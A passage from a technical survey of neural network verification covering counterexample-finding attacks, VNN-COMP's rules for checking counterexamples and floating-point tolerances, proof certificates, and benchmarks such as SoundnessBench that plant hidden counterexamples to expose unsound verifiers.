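When no attack found a violation, BaB-Attack usually still came closer to one than the other attacks did. On the four networks that Zhang and colleagues plot, its lowest margins were noticeably smaller than those of PGD and AutoAttack. This shows that the earlier attacks hadn't reached the minimum margin, though it doesn't settle whether the property holds.

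### Which part finds the counterexamples

Zhang and colleagues tested the parts by switching them on one at a time. The table gives the counterexamples found on 20 instances for A and 616 for B.

| Version | A (of 20) | B (of 616) |
|---|---|---|
| Random beam search | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search guided by bounds | 16 | 6 |
| Guided, with diving | 16 | 10 |
| Guided, with neighbourhood search | 20 | 31 |
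| Guided, with both | 20 | 32 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that guidance from the verifier helps significantly. It doubles the number of successes on A but adds only two on B, which is weak evidence because the method makes random choices. With T = 0.1, guided sampling may also be close to random sampling among the parts with negative bounds.

Neighbourhood search makes the largest difference on B, where it raises the count from 6 to 31. Adding diving raises it only to 32. No version runs neighbourhood search without the beam, so it isn't clear how much the beam matters when neighbourhood search is used. The beam might help mainly by supplying the pool with better near misses.

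The published thresholds suggest that the two methods behind the contrast between 10 and 31 differ in only one way. Diving sets C to 1.0, so it fixes only the ReLUs on which the whole pool agrees. Neighbourhood search uses a threshold of 0.0. Taken literally, that would free every ReLU and bring back the full problem, so it presumably means freeing any ReLU on which at least one near miss differs. Both methods then fix the same ReLUs in the same states, but the diving programs also include the beam's splits.

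If the program works this way, the neighbourhood search does better on B because it omits those splits. The beam often chooses a subdomain that contains no counterexample, so searching inside it cannot succeed. The pool seems to be a better guide to the right pattern than the lower bounds. This fits the doubts about Oliva, whose advantage may also have little to do with reading the bounds correctly. Running the neighbourhood search on its own would be a simple check.

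Zhang and colleagues present BaB-Attack as a tool for instances that faster attacks leave unsolved, since it can easily take minutes where PGD takes seconds. It is also limited to networks small enough for a verifier to handle. In slides for the paper, they say that it has become part of α,β-CROWN.

### What later verifiers have settled

In 2022 it was unclear whether the undecided instances had counterexamples that were too hard to find or were true properties that were too hard to prove. Later verifiers have resolved much of this uncertainty. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports results for a family of networks that seems to include B, C, D and E.

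They don't use the letters A to H, so the networks have to be matched by their accuracies. On MNIST CNN-A-Adv, β-CROWN proves 71.0% of images robust, and attacks show that at most 76.5% are robust. The 2022 figures were 67.5% and 73.6% for B, and 81.7% and 82.2% for A. These suggest that the network is B, although the 2022 appendix describes A as the network from this family. By the same comparison, E is probably CNN-A-Mix, and C and D are probably CNN-A-Adv-4 and CNN-A-Adv, though the matches for C and D are less certain.

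The table gives the percentage of images proven robust. The upper bound is the share for which no attack found a counterexample.

| Network | Probable match | β-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | B | 71.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv-4 | C | 46.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 49.5 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Adv | D | 45.5 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 50.0 |
| CIFAR CNN-A-Mix | E | 42.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 53.0 |

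All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests 200 images per network. If so, β-CROWN left 11 images undecided on the MNIST network, and BICCOS proved 10 of them robust. Over all four networks, the number of undecided images fell from 48 to 16. At least two thirds of the images that β-CROWN couldn't decide were therefore robust, so no attack on them could have succeeded.

BaB-Attack falsified only 5% of the hard instances on B, but if about nine in ten have no counterexample, as the newer sample suggests, that could be a large share of the instances that can be falsified. This estimate is imprecise because the sample has only 11 undecided images, and they come from a different set. On E, 10 of 22 undecided images are still open, so there may be more counterexamples to find.

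Most of this progress came from cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten a relaxation without excluding any real counterexample. BICCOS, which *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025) introduces, derives them from the search itself. For example, suppose branch and bound proves that no counterexample has ReLU 1 active and ReLU 2 inactive. With s = 1 for an active ReLU and s = 0 for an inactive one, the verifier can add

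s₁ ≤ s₂

to the relaxation everywhere else in the tree. An ordinary branch-and-bound search would use the proof to discard one subdomain and then forget it. BICCOS also tries to strengthen each cut by keeping only the ReLUs that influenced the proof most, so that the cut rules out more patterns.

Zhou and colleagues' clipping verifies no additional images on these four networks, but it shortens the average time by 8% to 21%. For each ReLU split, bound propagation provides a linear condition that every input in the subdomain must satisfy, and clipping uses this condition to shrink the input box or tighten the ranges of other neurons. This takes 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 seconds for a linear programming solver stopped after ten iterations. The smaller box could also help an attack, since PGD could clip its steps to that box when searching a ReLU subdomain.

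Better choices of which ReLU to split have closed less of the gap. For the first five rounds, *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* replaces FSB, α,β-CROWN's usual rule, with one that simulates two levels of splits before choosing. On 200 instances each of MNIST CNN-A-Adv, CNN-A-Mix and the wider CNN-B-Adv, the average time on solved instances fell by 16% to 22%, but the number solved did not change.

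CNN-B-Adv, which wasn't in the 2022 experiments, still has a wide gap between the 51.5% of images that the best version of Clip-and-Verify proves robust and the upper bound of 65.0%. A full mixed-integer search is unlikely to close this gap. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) finds that approach uncompetitive on complex instances, even small ones, and instead uses mixed-integer programs for only part of the network.

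F, the network with the most hard instances in 2022, has no clear match in Zhou and colleagues' results. It is also the only one of the six networks with ordinary training, so the results for the other five are least useful for estimating how many counterexamples remain for F.

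## Returning a counterexample and checking it

To get credit for a counterexample in VNN-COMP, a tool has to write it to a text file. The organisers' script then reads the file, runs the network again and checks for the violation. Rounding, a wrong scale or a bug in the code that writes the file can each make a real counterexample fail this check.

### The file and the check

The competition stores networks in ONNX, a common file format for trained models, and properties in VNN-LIB, a small query language. For the running example f, a VNN-LIB file asks for a counterexample, an input between −1 and 1 whose output is zero or less:

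```
; Allowed inputs
(assert (>= X_0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
; Violation
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

As Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, version 1.0 of the language relies on a naming convention, in which names starting with X stand for inputs and names starting with Y for outputs. Tools return their counterexamples in a similar format. This made-up file reports the one at x = 1:

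```
sat
((X_0 1.0)
 (Y_0 -0.1))
```

The counterexample then has to survive five steps:

1. The tool writes the input values, and the outputs it computed, as decimal numbers.
2. The checker reads the inputs back and converts them to the number type that the network expects.
3. The checker tests the input constraints.
4. It runs the original network on the input.
5. It tests the output condition on the result.

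The reported output of −0.1 does not affect the verdict. Ladner and colleagues explain that the organisers discard all reported outputs and recompute them by running the networks in ONNX Runtime, because some tools omitted the outputs or gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they use the same check to settle disagreements between tools. A tool that reports a violation must supply an input that proves it. If the input passes the check, any unsat answer on the same instance is wrong.

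Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no formal syntax, so each tool had its own parser and accepted slightly different files. Daggitt (2025), in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, announced a version with a formal grammar, ready-made parsers and a standard way to start a verifier. The new version also requires a number type for every input and output. In version 1.0, the user couldn't specify whether a property was about 32-bit, 64-bit or exact real numbers. In version 2.0, a file for f would declare its input as `(declare-input X float32 [1])` and refer to it as `X[0]`.

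### How a real counterexample can fail

Networks usually compute with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits, while a checker may test the limits in 64 bits, with about sixteen. If an input may be at most 0.1, the nearest 32-bit number is about 0.1000000015, so an attack that clips in 32 bits and writes out every digit can return an input just over the limit. The tool can avoid this by clipping to the largest 32-bit number below the limit, about 0.0999999940. But if the property fixes the input at exactly 0.1, no 32-bit number satisfies it, and a counterexample can pass only if the checker tests the decimal number in the file before converting it to 32 bits.

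This problem gets worse with more inputs, because attacks often end at a corner of the box. If each limit rounds outward half the time, a corner stays inside the box with probability 1/32 when there are five inputs and about one in a billion when there are 30.

Writing too few digits can also lose a counterexample. The function f crosses zero at 17/18, and an attack that stops just past that point, at x = 0.944449, has found a real violation with a margin of about −0.000008. If the tool writes only four decimal places, the file contains 0.9444, where f is 0.00008 and the property holds. Nine significant digits are enough to recover any 32-bit floating-point number exactly, and seventeen are enough for a 64-bit one.

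Preprocessing causes larger errors. DNNF's attacks, for example, search a rescaled box from 0 to 1. On the network g(x) = |x| − 0.1, with x in [−1, 1], the counterexample x = 0 corresponds to 0.5 in the attack's box. If the tool didn't convert it back, the file would contain 0.5, where the margin is 0.4. A similar error can occur with images if the tool writes the pixels in a different order from the network's input order.

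Many tools also simplify the network before they analyse it. Between 0.5 and 1, f equals 1.7 − 1.8x, and a tool could use this shorter formula. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic but can round differently, which may change the sign of the result near 17/18. VNN-LIB 1.0 made some changes to the network unavoidable because it allowed only one network with one input and one output. To compare two networks, users had to merge them into one ONNX file. As Roy and colleagues point out, the verifier then worked on a different file from those in use.

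Even the unmodified network can return different outputs on different machines, because the result of a floating-point sum can depend on the order of addition. Slides by Szasz (2025) give an example in 64 bits. A 64-bit float cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³, and so does adding 1 a second time. Adding the two ones first gives the correct sum, 2⁵³ + 2. The result can also depend on precision, since 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32 bits and 1 in 64 bits.

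Ordinary networks rarely contain such extreme values. But a neuron may add up thousands of terms, and a graphics processor may add them in a different order from a CPU. The results usually differ only in their last few digits, but that is enough to change the verdict if the margin is close to zero.

An attack that stops at the first violation it finds is especially vulnerable to these errors, but it could take a few more steps to enlarge the violation. From x = 0.944449, one more step of 0.25, clipped at 1, lowers the margin to −0.1, which is far too large for a rounding error to reverse. Extra steps don't help when even the worst violation is tiny. A tool can also check its own answer by reloading the file and running it through ONNX Runtime on a CPU, then keep searching if the violation is gone.

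### Why a tolerance changes the problem

Earlier editions of the competition dealt with rounding by accepting counterexamples that missed a constraint by no more than a small tolerance. But the tolerance changes the problem the verifier has to solve.

Suppose the property for f covers only inputs up to 0.9444. The smallest margin is then 0.00008, so the property is true and the right answer is unsat. If the checker has a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the input, it also accepts x = 0.9445. The margin there is −0.0001, so a tool that wrongly answers sat and returns this input passes the check. A tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the output has the same effect, because 0.00008 then counts as "zero or less" and x = 0.9444 passes.

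Two tools could give contradictory answers that both counted as correct, because one had correctly solved the original problem and the other the relaxed one. Ladner and colleagues give this as their reason for changing the rules in 2026.

The effect of an input tolerance also depends on the network. Moving x by 10⁻⁶ changes f by at most 0.0000018, but the same move changes the output by 0.001 in a network whose output changes by 1,000 per unit of input. An image network has thousands of inputs, and a counterexample could use the tolerance on all of them at once.

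### The two rankings of 2025

In 2025, the VNN-COMP organisers found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They write in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that they had not seen this in previous competitions, and they attribute it to floating-point rounding. Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told participants that the organisers would therefore publish two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one with a small tolerance. The 2025 report gives this tolerance as 10⁻⁶. The only difference between the two rankings was that NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place.

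The effect on individual answers was larger than the effect on the ranking. This table gives the number of unsat answers counted as correct in the regular track, and the number of answers counted as errors.

| Tool | Correct unsat, no tolerance | Correct unsat, 10⁻⁶ | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
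| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

For every tool, the sat count is the same in both sets, and errors increase by as much as correct unsat answers decrease. The tolerance therefore only made borderline counterexamples count against other tools' unsat answers.

The results without a tolerance therefore gave points for contradictory answers. Of the 200 instances in the CIFAR-100 benchmark, NNV got credit for proving 190, and α,β-CROWN got credit for counterexamples to 29. At least 19 instances must have counted as both proven and violated, and NNV has exactly 19 errors with the tolerance. Those errors would reduce its score on this benchmark from 100 to zero, which explains nearly all of the 99 points it lost overall and why it swapped places with nnenum.

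NNV's 19 answers were probably wrong. The benchmark's designers deliberately included known adversarial examples for about 18% of instances, which would be about 36 of the 200, so NNV's 190 unsat answers could hardly all have been right. Under the strict check, wrong unsat answers went unpenalized because the counterexamples to them narrowly failed. A loose check, conversely, can penalize a correct proof.

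The safeNLP sentence-classification benchmark had even more contradictions. Of its 1,080 instances, SobolBox got credit for 795 unsat answers and α,β-CROWN for 647 counterexamples, so at least 362 instances were counted as both unsat and sat. A fully valid counterexample from any tool should have invalidated SobolBox's answer, so presumably every tool's counterexample failed the strict check on these instances.

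The more likely explanation is that many of the inputs were slightly outside the box. The safeNLP networks have 30 inputs, and rounding a corner of such a box will almost always move it outside unless the tool rounds inward. Differences between machines don't seem to be a sufficient explanation, because they matter only when the output is extremely close to the limit.

### The rule of 2026

In 2026, the organisers removed the tolerance on inputs and put borderline outputs in a separate class. They run each counterexample with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, and the verdict depends on the result:

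| Input constraints | Output condition | Points | Can it count against an unsat answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| met exactly | met exactly | 10 | yes |
| met exactly | missed by at most 10⁻⁴ | 10 | no |
| not met exactly | any | −150 | no |
| met exactly | missed by more than 10⁻⁴ | −150 | no |

The second row protects tools whose counterexample is mathematically valid but produces a slightly different output in ONNX Runtime. In the example with inputs up to 0.9444, the point 0.9445 is now invalid because it lies outside the range. The point 0.9444 still earns full points even though the property is true, and so does a proof of the property. The new rule therefore still lets contradictory answers both score, but it prevents the borderline answer from lowering the other tool's score.

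The output tolerance is also a hundred times larger than in 2025. A tool could exploit this by returning sat whenever its attack reached a margin below 10⁻⁴, even a positive one. There is no sign that any tool did so, but a smaller reward for borderline answers would remove the incentive.

The organisers call the rule a compromise. ONNX Runtime computes with limited precision, so its output isn't necessarily the exact value that many verifiers assume. A counterexample very close to the boundary can still change class depending on how the network is run. Fixing the software and the tolerance makes the verdicts reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that validity still depends on the implementation. The hardware can also vary, because the checks run on the CPU of the machine type that each tool's developers chose. Two tools that return the same input may therefore have it checked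 on different processors.

A better definition would have to start with ONNX. Roy and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal semantics, which would define mathematically what each operation must return. A working group formed in 2024 to write one for part of the format, but it has not announced a release date. VNN-LIB 2.0 works around this by listing what a network format must define, including the function each network computes, and leaving the definitions to the format. The same query can then refer to floating-point or real arithmetic. This makes the query precise once someone has defined the network's operations, but it doesn't determine what the network in an existing ONNX file should output.

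### Agate's rejected answers

A mistake at this stage can outweigh a verifier's correct answers. Agate gave 254 correct unsat answers, but its final score was zero because the organisers counted 955 others as incorrect or lacking a counterexample. Shriver, its developer, traces the invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that processes them after the search.

The results on four benchmarks give some idea of what went wrong.

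| Benchmark | Instances | Counterexamples from α,β-CROWN | Agate's correct proofs | Agate's penalties | Agate's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 47 | 85 | 46 | −6,050 |
| cersyve | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −900 |
| cGAN | 21 | 12 | 0 | 18 | −2,700 |
| Challenging certified training | 60 | 11 | 0 | 3 | −450 |

On ACAS Xu and cersyve, the number of penalties is almost the same as the number of false properties. This suggests that Agate's attack worked and only the files were wrong. With valid files, Agate would have had 1,310 points on ACAS Xu and a benchmark score of about 70 out of 100. If it had answered "unknown" instead of returning invalid files, it would still have had 850 points and a score of about 46.

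The bug probably doesn't explain all of Agate's penalties on cGAN. α,β-CROWN proved eight of these 21 properties, so if those proofs are right, at most 13 are false. Agate has 18 penalties, so at least five were for true properties. Unsat would have been the correct answer for those, so Agate must have reported violations that don't exist. This fits Shriver's description of the bug as only "contributing to" the poor result.

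Agate would have prevented most of the damage by running each counterexample through ONNX Runtime and answering "unknown" if the counterexample failed. This check takes one run of the network per answer, and it is worthwhile even for a tool that makes few errors. In 2025, CORA answered 11 of the 12 cersyve instances correctly, but a single error brought its total to −40, which the competition counts as zero.

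Other tools also had errors in 2026, with 94 for NeuralSAT and 58 for nnenum. A year earlier, without a tolerance, NeuralSAT had only 5, although both reports list the same version of its code. The regular track also grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, so the new rule may explain only part of the increase. The published counts combine invalid counterexamples with false unsat answers, so it is hard to tell how many errors occurred at this last step.

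### Checking a proof instead

An unsat answer has no equally simple check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) works with a version of Marabou that produces proofs of unsat answers. Each proof is a tree that follows the verifier's splits, and every leaf contains evidence that its subdomain has no counterexample. The paper explains that recording a whole proof can take a lot of memory, even for a small network.

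The safe network h = 0.6 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5) has a proof with only two leaves. Let a be the output of the first ReLU and b the output of the second. A counterexample would need 0.6 + a − b ≤ 0. The proof splits on the second ReLU:

- If it is inactive, then b ≤ 0. The first ReLU always satisfies −a ≤ 0. Adding both inequalities to the condition for a counterexample gives 0.6 ≤ 0.
- If it is active, then b − x − 0.5 ≤ 0. The first ReLU always satisfies x − a ≤ 0. Adding both to the same condition gives 0.1 ≤ 0.

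Both results are impossible, so h has no counterexample. In general, the proof multiplies each inequality by its own non-negative number before adding them. Each leaf stores these multipliers, which are all 1 in this example. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a leaf's linear constraints have no solution. According to *PICID* (2025), a verifier can construct them while solving the leaf's linear program.

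The checker has to confirm that the cases cover everything, that each inequality follows from the network or the property, and that the sums are correct. Checking each leaf takes only simple arithmetic, but a search with 50,000 splits has 50,001 leaves. By contrast, checking a counterexample takes one run of the network, even if BaB-Attack took an hour to find it.

Proofs also contain lemmas, which derive one bound from another. For example, if a ReLU's input is never above 1.5, its output isn't either. The checker must first confirm the bound on the input, which requires another list of multipliers, and then the step to the output. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens proofs by removing lemmas that the verifier derived but didn't need for the result. This reduces the memory the proof takes up and the time needed to check it.

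A proof is useful only if users can trust the checker. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes the first certified proof checker for neural network verification, which checks Marabou's proofs. Certifying a whole verifier this way would be nearly infeasible, because mature verifiers are complex libraries that run on several platforms. The checker needs little more than the Farkas lemma and the structure of the tree. Verifiers that give probabilistic guarantees have no comparable certificate yet, because their proofs would require formal libraries for probability theory.

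VNN-COMP doesn't require proofs, and Marabou didn't enter in 2026. The organisers described proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal in both 2025 and 2026. NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on generating and checking such proofs. Storing evidence for every discarded subdomain could add substantial overhead for tools that process subdomains in large batches on a graphics processor.

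Proofs would expose many verifier bugs but wouldn't settle every disagreement. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* points out that current verifiers assume an ideal mathematical version of the network, whereas the competition checks counterexamples by running the real file. If the smallest exact margin is 10⁻⁹, the property holds, but rounding can make the computed margin negative. A correct proof and a counterexample would then both pass their checks.

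## When the attack finds nothing: hidden counterexamples and false proofs

If every attack on a false property fails, a wrong unsat answer earns full points in VNN-COMP. In 2023, one benchmark especially open to this error asked for robustness proofs for vision transformers. No participant falsified any instance, and Marabou reported every property as proven. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these claims later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

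The competition still can't check such answers. Ladner and colleagues credit ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, with proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances in 2026. α,β-CROWN proved 123, and again no tool falsified any. ACT's answers may all be right, but its lead is surprising, since it proved only 35 properties on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The designers of the vision-transformer benchmark had removed the instances that PGD could falsify, and they warn that the remaining ones may not reveal unsound verifiers.

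### Planting a counterexample

For SoundnessBench, Zhou and colleagues train small classifiers to misclassify chosen points and resist attacks elsewhere, so the counterexamples are known in advance. If a verifier returns unsat (no counterexample exists) for a region containing one of these points, it has a bug, regardless of what other tools return.

Each model gets 20 random inputs with coordinates between −1 and 1, and each input gets a random label, 0 or 1. Each input is the centre of a box with a radius of 0.2 or 0.5, and the boxes don't overlap. Ten of the boxes have a planted point that lies at least 98% of the way from the centre to the edge in every coordinate. The other ten have none, so developers can't assume that every property is false.

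Training minimises the sum of two losses. The first creates the mistake. If r is the right class's score at the planted point and w is the wrong class's score, the loss is

max(0, r − w + 0.01)

The published formula seems to take r at the original input, but the stated goal requires both scores at the planted point. With r = 0.3 and w = 0.1, the loss is 0.21. It reaches zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, and then it no longer pushes training to enlarge the violation. Cross-entropy would keep increasing the lead, which makes the counterexample easier to find.

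The second loss is adversarial training. In every epoch, PGD searches each box for a point with a low margin, and training pushes the network to classify that point correctly. This conflicts with the first loss, and correcting one point often makes the network misclassify points it had already learned. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the points from the last 300 epochs and train on all of them together.

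They tested both ideas on four versions of a small convolutional network, with five training runs for each. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the four versions.

| Training method | Hidden counterexamples per ten planted |
|---|---|
| Capped loss, 300 epochs of attack points | 5.8 to 10.0 |
| Capped loss, 100 epochs | 3.6 to 8.0 |
| Capped loss, 10 epochs or only the latest | 0 |
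| No capped loss, 300 epochs | 0 to 1.2 |

### Checking that it stays hidden

Training produced a real mistake at all 260 planted points, ten in each of 26 models. Zhou and colleagues then attacked every box with AutoAttack and with 1,000 restarts of PGD, each 5,000 steps long. The PGD attack alone allows up to five million gradient computations per box, compared with 6,400 under the MATLAB interface's defaults. They discarded the 54 boxes where an attack found a counterexample, including all ten from one model, which left 206 hidden counterexamples.

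The violated regions are tiny. On two of the models, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points are from the nearest correctly classified input. The average distance was 0.00026 for the first model, in boxes of radius 0.5, and 0.00073 for the second, in boxes of radius 0.2. The first model has 25 inputs, so if its violated region were a cube extending 0.00026 in each direction, random sampling would hit it about once in 10⁸² tries.

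"Hidden" means only that these attacks failed to find the counterexamples. The verifiers in the experiments did find a few of them. For the sigmoid networks, Zhou and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN with input splitting falsified 65% of the instances, but this is an average over two models, one of which has only one hidden counterexample. The percentages work out to four of the eleven counterexamples found.

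### Which verifiers made false claims

Zhou and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and the 2023 and 2024 competition versions of Marabou, with 100 seconds per instance. The table gives the number of false proofs, calculated from their percentages. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for splitting neurons and the second for splitting inputs.

| Model | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
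|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same networks because both compute their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and outputs the mean of each window. The library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. With five values in a row and a window of three, a step of one gives three overlapping means, while a step of three leaves room for only one. When the assumption was wrong, auto_LiRPA gave no warning and returned invalid bounds. Its developers fixed the bug after Zhou and colleagues sent them the test cases.

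Agreement between verifiers is good evidence that a proof is correct only if they compute their bounds independently, so the shared library also weakens the usual check of comparing tools. With neuron splitting, two verifiers agreed on ten false proofs, and a third tool built on auto_LiRPA could have made the same mistake.

The cause of Marabou's errors is still unknown, though its developers suspect the way it works with Gurobi's quadratic programming engine. On the vision transformers, Marabou 2023 also reported proofs for all 20 boxes without planted counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of them. If no counterexamples had been planted in other boxes, this would have looked like a clear win for Marabou.

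PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but neither supports the vision transformers. They also proved nothing on the average-pooling networks, even in the boxes without planted points. A verifier that times out on an instance can't give a wrong answer there, so the absence of false claims may be due to slowness as much as to correct code.

### How large a bug must be

Zhou and colleagues deliberately added two bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see which errors the benchmark can detect. One bug shrank the input box and the ranges of the inner neurons toward their values at the centre. The other dropped a random share of the new subdomains after each split.

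The first false proof appeared only when the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%, depending on the model and the verifier. Every planted point lies at least 98% of the way to the edge, so shrinking the box by just over 2% excludes it from the search. The benchmark therefore missed a wide range of serious bugs.

The results for dropped subdomains help explain why. The benchmark exposed this bug only when the verifier dropped at least 38% to 45% of the new subdomains. But dropping only 10% would usually lose a counterexample that takes 20 successive splits to isolate, because the relevant subdomain survives with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

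A false proof also requires the search to finish. If each split creates two parts and the verifier drops 10% of them, 1.8 parts remain on average. Unless the bounds prove many of these parts safe, the list of unresolved parts keeps growing until time runs out. If the verifier drops 50%, an average of one part remains per split, so the list stops growing even if the bounds prove none of them safe. The thresholds of 38% to 45% are close to that point, which suggests that they mostly reflect how many parts the verifier must drop for the buggy search to finish in time.

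Even on the boxes without planted points, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved only 35% of the properties for these models when splitting inputs. Networks that are easier to verify should therefore expose smaller bugs, and a longer time limit might also help.

### SoundnessBench in the 2026 competition

The version in VNN-COMP 2026 has 60 instances on two ReLU networks, with an average limit of 150 seconds.

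| Tool | Proven | Falsified | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple's basic PGD attack found none of the counterexamples, but the best verifiers now can. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. Vibecheck's result is more informative because α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the benchmark, so their tool wasn't tested blind. Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant. Vibecheck had no penalties in either track of the competition, although code written this way might be expected to contain subtle errors.

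Each penalty could be for either a false proof or an invalid counterexample. α,β-CROWN's single penalty reduced its total from 590 points to 440 and put it behind Vibecheck, which had 530. NeuralSAT's eight penalties reduced its total from 270 points to −930.

The organisers settled disagreements by checking returned counterexamples, even on benchmarks with known answers. They say they will explore using the known answers in future competitions. Until then, a false proof on SoundnessBench can earn points if no tool finds the planted counterexample. The 2026 version also contains no vision transformer, so it can't test claims like ACT's.

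### Formulas with known answers

Each instance of SAT ReLU, a benchmark by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, encodes a random logical formula of the kind used in the NP-completeness proof. The instance's correct answer depends on whether the formula has a solution, and half of the 100 formulas do. The formulas have 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable.

The network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU per clause and two per variable, so the largest possible formula needs 700 ReLUs. The first output reaches 1 only if the input satisfies the formula, and the second is positive whenever some coordinate of the input is strictly between 0 and 1. A counterexample must have a first output of at least 1 and a second output of at most 0. One exists exactly when the formula has a solution.

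α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright, a verifier from the University of Kent, answered all 100 instances correctly in 2026. CORA had one penalty, on a formula that has a solution. SuperSimple had 14 penalties, enough to reduce its score on the benchmark to zero.

The benchmark is better at testing proofs of true properties than at catching false proofs. NNV and n2v found all 50 counterexamples but proved none of the 50 true properties. The counterexamples may have been easy to find because a random formula with few clauses usually has many solutions. When the opening attack succeeds, the verifier stops before its proof search runs, so that instance can't reveal a bug in the search.

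### Properties that are true by construction

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, build the opposite kind of test. They prove with a short mathematical argument that their instances have no counterexample. If a verifier returns sat, either its counterexample is invalid or rounding has changed the network's output.

One construction makes the network constant on the allowed inputs. For x in [−1, 1], the expression

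t + ReLU(−1 − x) + ReLU(x − 1)

always equals t, because both ReLUs are inactive. Its output can feed into a second network of any size. If that network classifies t correctly, the property holds for every allowed x. A verifier that doesn't notice that the expression is constant may spend a long time analysing the second network.

Another construction uses ReLUs that are unstable but can't both be inactive. With x in [−1, 1], take

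max(ReLU(x + 0.1), ReLU(−x + 0.1))

This equals |x| + 0.1, so it is never below 0.1. If a verifier bounds the two ReLUs separately, each can be zero, so the lower bound is also zero, which doesn't prove that the value is positive. Troxell and colleagues combine many such pairs to make the instance harder without changing the answer.

A third method uses a mixed-integer program to compute the smallest input change that would alter the network's prediction, then sets the allowed radius just below that size. The property then holds by a very small margin, which tests numerical precision. But the ground-truth label is less independent than in the other constructions, because it relies on a solver that also works with limited precision.

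Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers and report several problems with numerical tolerances and one implementation bug. Their instances can't reveal false proofs, because the correct answer to every one is unsat. SoundnessBench can reveal them, but a program that always answered "unknown" would never make a false claim on it, so a useful test suite needs both kinds of instance.

### Comparing bounds with real runs

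ACT includes a test that doesn't need a known answer. According to its description in the competition report, it runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether the values fall within the bounds the verifier computed. Liu and Sui published this method in 2026.

In the safe network h from the running example, the input to the second ReLU is x + 0.5, which ranges from −0.5 to 1.5 for x in [−1, 1]. Suppose a bug gives this input an upper limit of 1.2. Running h at x = 1 produces 1.5 and exposes the error, even though h has no counterexample. A random x would expose it 15% of the time, because x has to be above 0.7.

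The method can therefore find bugs on true properties and identify the layer where a bound first fails, but it can miss an error that affects only a small part of the input set. It also can't detect when a verifier drops subdomains, because the bounds the verifier does compute may all be correct. SoundnessBench can detect that bug if the search finishes.

Developers could also combine the two methods. If a verifier produces a false proof on SoundnessBench, they can run the planted point through the network and compare each neuron's value with the bounds the verifier computed for it. Zhou and colleagues mention another debugging tool, DelBugV, which shrinks a network that triggers a bug to the part that causes the error.

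### How rounding can produce a false proof

A verifier can also give a false proof when its algorithm is correct, because computers round. Consider the function

q(x) = (2⁵³ + x) − 2⁵³, with x between 0.9 and 1

In exact arithmetic, q(x) equals x. But the next 64-bit floating-point number above 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2, so the computer rounds 2⁵³ + x down to 2⁵³, and the subtraction gives zero.

Suppose one property requires q to stay below 0.5 and another requires it to stay above 0.5. The verifier's answers depend on how it computes the range of q.

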